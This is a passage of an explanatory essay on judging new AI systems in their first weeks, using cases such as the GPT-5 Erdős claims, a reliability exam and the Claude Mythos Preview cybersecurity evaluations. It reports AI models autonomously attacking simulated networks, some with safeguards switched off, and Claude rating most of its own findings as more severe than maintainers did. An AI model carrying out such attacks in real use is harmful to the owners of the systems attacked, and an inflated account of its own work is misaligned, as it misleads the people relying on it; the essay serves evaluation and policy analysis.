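The newest design avoids the refusals by giving everyone AI. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot in which participants had eight hours to speed up a program that trains a language model. METR randomly assigned them one of two Anthropic models, the newer Fable 5 or the older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to get as far as the others got in eight, a speed-up of 1.8 times. This measures how much better the newer model is on one task without relying on anyone's impression. It doesn't measure how much time either model saves compared with working without AI, which the 2025 trial set out to do.

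### The Erdős problems

Paul Erdős, a Hungarian mathematician, left behind hundreds of unsolved problems, and the mathematician Thomas Bloom runs a website that tracks them. In October 2025, OpenAI staff announced that GPT-5 had solved several problems the site listed as open. Bloom objected that "open" on his site meant only that he didn't know of a solution. GPT-5 had found solutions other people had already published. Kevin Weil, the OpenAI vice president whose post had drawn the most attention, deleted it.

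Finding a forgotten paper that the keeper of the list had missed is useful work, and a more careful announcement could have said that GPT-5 had done this. Instead, people who knew that GPT-5 had produced correct solutions assumed that it had also worked them out. After the embarrassment, it was easy to make the opposite mistake and treat the false claim as evidence that AI couldn't solve such problems.

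In May 2026 an internal OpenAI model disproved one of Erdős's best-known conjectures. He had proposed in 1946 that, for points in a plane, the largest possible number of pairs exactly one unit apart grows only slightly faster than the number of points. Nine outside mathematicians verified the model's proof, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (2026). This was a different model, so its success doesn't make the October announcement true. But it showed, within seven months, that the announcement's collapse was a poor guide to what AI would be able to do in mathematics.

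## How can a new AI system be judged in its first weeks?

OpenAI's staff could have avoided their mistaken claim about the Erdős problems by asking whether anyone had already published the solutions. Simple questions like this would have exposed many of the other mistaken claims, and people can ask them without seeing a system's code. The order of the questions matters, because it makes little sense to compare a system's score with a person's before finding out who picked the examples.

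### Seven questions to ask in order

1. Who chose the examples, and from how many? A good answer gives the number of attempts and a rule for choosing that someone fixed before seeing the results. Yu and colleagues' blinded test of MYCIN did well on this.

2. Does the same task work again, and in different words? A good answer gives a success rate over many tries, including versions of the task with other names, numbers or phrasing.

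3. Could the tasks have been in the training data? The best answer is that somebody wrote them after the training ended, or kept them private. GPT-6 Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test based on known software flaws, but OpenAI reported only 39% on a version rebuilt from flaws of the previous three months. The newer flaws may also have been harder, so the gap doesn't measure how much the model had memorized.

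4. What do people or simpler programs score? A good answer puts them through the same tasks under the same conditions. Fooling a quarter of judges in a short chat sounds impressive until one learns that ELIZA does it too.

5. Did anyone try hard to draw out the best performance? A good answer describes the prompts, tools and budget, and says whether results were still improving when the testers stopped. This matters most for claims that a system can't do something.

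6. Is the claim about this system, its successors or its effects? A good answer names the version, and a forecast should come with a deadline.

7. What evidence would come from real use? A good answer names a measure in advance, such as patients who recover, and says what it will be compared with. For Watson, most researchers counted agreement with doctors, which couldn't show whether patients were better off.

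### How much a clean record proves

If a system's true failure rate is p, its chance of passing 30 independent trials without a failure is (1 − p)^30. A system that fails one time in ten would do so about 4% of the time. Statisticians often use 5% as the cutoff for such a chance, and solving (1 − p)^30 = 0.05 gives a failure rate of 9.5%. For other numbers of trials, the answer is close to 3 divided by the number of trials, which is known as the rule of three. After 30 trials without a failure, the true failure rate could therefore still be as high as about 10%, and after 300 it could be about 1%.

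The trials have to be independent, so 30 repeats of one question at temperature 0 count as one.

A short run of trials without an error leaves doubt about a system's reliability, and that doubt matters most for long jobs. A system that is right 98% of the time on each independent step completes 20 steps without an error about 67% of the time (0.98^20). It would take about 150 error-free trials of a single step to show that a system is that good, and few people who review a new system in its first week run that many. After only 30 error-free trials, its success rate per step could still be 90%, and then it would complete the 20-step job without an error just 12% of the time.

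### Humanity's First Exam

In *Humanity's First Exam* (2026), Kelly, Kementsietsidis and colleagues at Google built a test around the second question. They collected embarrassing mistakes by AI models that people had shared on social media, then wrote new questions that people find easy. One question shows a picture of coffee mugs and asks how many of those in front have no steam rising from them. The exam has 544 questions, in groups of four closely related ones.

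The five best of 18 models got 96% to 98% right on a single try. The same five averaged 86% when they had to be right consistently across repeated tries and related questions. These results are compatible, because a system that is right 97% of the time gets four independent questions in a row right only 89% of the time. Across all 18 models, the gap between a model's best performance and what it did every time ranged from about 8 to 80 percentage points.

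The highest consistency score was 92.4%. Rojas (2026), in *An AI reliability test scored one chatbot at over 92 percent*, reports that a model from one of Google's rivals earned it, so Google is unlikely to have designed the test to favor its own.

These failure rates are probably higher than the rates for easy questions in general, because the researchers wrote each family around a question that at least one of five models had got wrong at least once in four tries. Marcus and Davis had screened their GPT-3 prompts in a similar way. Seeing what was in a picture was involved in 73% of the wrong answers, so someone who only types text should expect fewer mistakes. The exam is good evidence that the best models still fail at things almost anyone can do, but weaker evidence of how often an ordinary user will notice these failures.

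### The first week of Claude Mythos Preview

Anthropic announced the model Claude Mythos Preview on April 7, 2026. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) reported that the model had found thousands of serious software flaws that developers didn't know about, including some in every major operating system and web browser. It also stated that AI models could now "surpass all but the most skilled humans" at finding and exploiting such flaws. Anthropic withheld the model from the public but gave access to a group of large companies and more than 40 other organizations, with up to $100 million of free use, so that they could repair their software before similar models spread.

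Some people were convinced immediately. Simon Willison published a blog post that day titled *Anthropic's Project Glasswing—restricting Claude Mythos to security researchers—sounds necessary to me* (2026). A day later, Carvão (2026) called the project "a consequential cybersecurity breakthrough" in *Five Reasons Anthropic Kept Its Cybersecurity Breakthrough Invite-Only*.

Others suspected that publicity was a motive. Marcus's *What should we take from Anthropic’s (possibly) terrifying new report on Mythos?* quotes an expert who accepted some of the results but thought the story "smells overhyped". The expert objected that outsiders couldn't evaluate the model and that the role humans had played was unclear. According to *Are Mythos cyber capabilities overstated?*, the security specialist Bruce Schneier called the whole thing a marketing stunt. Despite this disagreement, governments saw a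 need for independent verification, as Stephenson Harwood's *That Mythos moment* notes.

### The questions applied to Mythos

Anthropic chose three examples from the thousands of flaws, including one that had survived for 27 years in an operating system known for its security. These examples showed the model at its best, and readers had no way to check the total. But for many flaws that were still unrepaired, Anthropic published a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from the details of the flaw. The hash doesn't reveal the details, but once they are public, anyone can use it to check that Anthropic already had them in April.

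Outsiders published repeated trials of Claude Mythos Preview within about a week. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, had received early access. AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities* describes a simulated 32-step attack on a small company's network. Mythos Preview completed it in 3 of 10 attempts, and no earlier model had completed it. Ten attempts are few, so the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 7% to 65%. If the steps were independent and equally hard, a model would need to get each one right about 96% of the time to finish the attack 30% of the time.

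Training data is less of a concern than usual for the flaws in real software, because even the software's developers hadn't known about them. But Anthropic also cited a test called CyberGym, which Epoch AI's *Are Mythos’ cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) describes as a set of 1,507 historical flaws. The model could have read about some of those in training.

AISI's estimate that people would need 20 hours for the simulated attack was less certain than its comparison with older models. Mythos Preview completed an average of 22 of the 32 steps, while the next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, had completed 16. AISI could make such comparisons quickly because it had been testing models' hacking skills since 2023.

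Older programs came closer to Mythos at finding flaws than at exploiting them. Epoch AI mentions a startup's claim that even some small, freely available models could recognize several of the flaws Anthropic had showcased, although recognizing a flaw is probably easier once someone has located it. The heavily checked software curl was a harder test, since its maintainers had reportedly already used several AI scanners. Mythos Preview found one minor flaw in it and raised four false alarms. The lead maintainer saw no evidence that it did noticeably better than the earlier tools.

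AISI made a serious attempt to draw out the model's full ability, letting it process up to 100 million tokens (short pieces of text) per attempt. Results were still improving at that limit, so the April scores were a minimum. They also came from an older version of the model. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that a newer version completed the same attack in 6 of 10 attempts, and a second simulation, which the older version had never finished, in 3 of 10. With so few attempts, either improvement could be luck, but Epoch AI also rates the newer version as much stronger.

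Anthropic's partners had the newer version of Claude Mythos from the start, which confused the comparison with OpenAI's GPT-5.5. The Decoder's *GPT-5.5 matches Claude Mythos in cyber attack tests* described the two models as on a par. Epoch AI found that some people who saw little difference between them had been looking at results for the older Mythos.

In June, Epoch AI combined the results of about fifteen tests, most of which measured the ability to exploit security flaws. It estimated that Mythos Preview was about seven months ahead of the trend since early 2025, with a plausible range of 3 to 13 months. Zvi Mowshowitz had judged early on, in *Claude Mythos #3*, that Mythos was in line with the trend after accounting for its size and the time that had passed, but that it had crossed a threshold in cybersecurity. Both judgments can be right, since his view of the trend concerned the model's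 abilities as a whole.

Epoch AI was less sure how much better newer models were at finding flaws. In May, the number of serious flaws reported by 21 notable organizations was 262% above their 2025 baseline. But the organizations were spending far more on the search, and older models might have found many of the same flaws with the same money. Willison (2026), in *Cybersecurity Looks Like Proof of Work Now*, took AISI's simulation as support for Anthropic's claims about identifying flaws, but the simulation couldn't settle the question because AISI had built a weak route into the network for models to find. Success there is weaker evidence that a model can find flaws in software that experts have searched for decades.

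### What had happened by the end of 2026

The first reports from real use were encouraging. Insurance Journal's *Fears of Unfettered Hacking Spurred by Anthropic’s Mythos AI Model Overstated* (2026) quotes a user who said in May that Mythos needed less elaborate prompts than older models, and a Cisco executive who said it helped experts reduce false alarms. *Anthropic widens Project Glasswing reach* (Davison, 2026) reports that about 50 partners had found more than 10,000 flaws by June.

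Finding a flaw makes software safer only once someone fixes it, and the fixes were slow. VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) counted 37,966 findings in Anthropic's public records in early November, of which 217 were marked as fixed. It attributed the discovery of 442 officially registered flaws to Anthropic, and attackers had used two of them.

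VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, published the least favorable count available. Cornelißen (2026), in *Glasswing*, checked it against Anthropic's own figures and found that maintainers had published repairs for 629 of the 5,087 flaws Anthropic had reported to them. That is 12%, compared with 0.6% by VulnCheck's count. The 12% figure is a fairer measure of the maintainers' response, because they cannot repair a flaw before hearing of it. Neither figure includes flaws that companies such as Microsoft repaired in their own products.

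Anthropic was partly responsible for the delay. Its *Launching an opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026) says that staff had reviewed only about 6,000 of more than 29,000 candidate flaws. Poireault's *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (2026) says that Anthropic then sent nearly 5,000 unchecked reports to maintainers who had asked for everything.

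The share of findings that prove valid depends on which ones people check. Outside security firms reviewed 6,376 of them and judged 94.2% valid, counting duplicates and flaws the maintainers chose not to fix. The maintainers of curl assessed 25 reports from Anthropic and found that 19 described no vulnerability. Since curl is one of the most thoroughly checked programs, it should produce more false alarms than most. In an analysis that Cornelißen cites, Claude also rated the severity of 91.5% of its findings as high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to 51.3%.

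| Date | Claim | About | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| April 2026 | Mythos Preview has found thousands of high-severity flaws (Anthropic) | Performance | Partly held; thousands of flaws were real, but many were less severe |
| April 2026 | Such abilities will soon spread (Anthropic) | Successors and rivals | Held; GPT-5.5 came close within weeks |
| April 2026 | The consequences could be severe (Anthropic) | Effects | Still open |
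| April 2026 | The project is a consequential breakthrough (Carvão) | Importance | Partly held; clear for exploiting flaws, less so for finding them |
| April 2026 | The story smells overhyped (expert quoted by Marcus) | Performance and effects | Partly held; repairs were slow, but the model was a real advance |
| April 2026 | The whole thing is a marketing stunt (Schneier) | Performance and motives | Failed as a judgment of the model; tests can't reveal motives |
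| April 2026 | Mythos Preview can attack small, weakly defended networks (AISI) | Performance | Held |

AISI made the most cautious claim in the table. It also reported that its simulation had no defenders watching the network and did not penalize the model for setting off alarms.

### Waiting can mean reacting too late

Seven months after the announcement, people were still arguing about what Mythos had achieved in real use. Anyone who waited for an answer before acting would have missed the period when early action could help. In 2025, AISI found that freely downloadable models were 6 to 10 months behind the best ones at hacking. It has since measured smaller gaps, but it doesn't assume that downloadable models will match the latest jumps as quickly. *Mythos and the Evolving Cyber Landscape*, from the policy institute IAPS, therefore urged governments to treat Mythos and the trend behind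 it as a national security risk requiring urgent action.

This is a good argument for acting on uncertain claims, but it doesn't make them more certain. Suppose holding a model back for two months costs $100 million and would prevent $5 billion in damage if the danger is real (both figures are invented). Holding it back is worthwhile if there is more than a 2% chance the danger is real. Someone could therefore think the announcement was probably exaggerated and still support the restriction.

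It also helps if the decision is easy to reverse. *Anthropic Debuts New "Safe" Mythos AI Model* (Mallett, 2026) reports that Anthropic released a restricted version of Mythos to the public in June. The delay therefore had limited consequences. MD Anderson's early commitment to Watson was much harder to undo.

### Tests age within months

A test can also become too easy before anyone has learned much from it. AISI spent five months building a harder simulated network, called Zero Energy, with stronger security and no planted way in. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that, with their safeguards switched off, both OpenAI models succeeded in every completed run. AISI's chief executive said the institute had expected the network "to hold for a lot longer" (Constantin, *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours*, 2026).

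GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded 12 times out of 12. Its true failure rate could still be about 22%, because a system that fails that often has about a 5% chance of passing all 12 runs ((1 − 0.22)^12 ≈ 0.05). Running the test more times may therefore be informative even after a perfect score.

Other tests have become outdated almost as fast. Anthropic reports that the best results on CyberGym rose from under 20% at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Live Science's *Acing this new AI exam* reports that Google's Gemini 3 scored 48.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of expert-level questions published only about a year before. In AISI's collection of shorter hacking tasks, the longest would take a human expert about 12 hours. Mythos Preview completed all six of the long ones every time, so AISI could tell that the model was good at such tasks, but not how long a task would have to be for the model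 to fail.

An old test is still useful for comparing a new model with earlier ones, as long as the earlier models didn't all get full marks. Testers also need new, private tasks hard enough for the new model to fail some of them. These take months to prepare, so the work has to begin before anyone knows which model they will be for.

### Which judgments can be made early

An outsider can establish within a few days that a system can do a particular task by seeing it succeed on new examples. If tests have already been prepared, outsiders can also measure its success rate under stated conditions and compare it with older systems. AISI did all of this for Mythos within about a week.

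Claims about rare failures, or about what a system cannot do, take more work to test but not necessarily more time. By the rule of three, showing that a system fails less than once in a thousand trials takes about 3,000 trials without a failure, which a well-funded team could run in a week if a computer can check the answers. Showing that a system lacks an ability takes a long and varied search, as it did with GPT-3, so in the first weeks the evidence usually supports only the claim that nobody has yet got the system to do the task.

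A system's effects depend on what other people do with it, so testers can't measure them in advance. In April 2026 AISI could find out whether Mythos was able to break into a simulated network, but not how many flaws maintainers would repair by November, because that depended on volunteers who had not yet received the reports.
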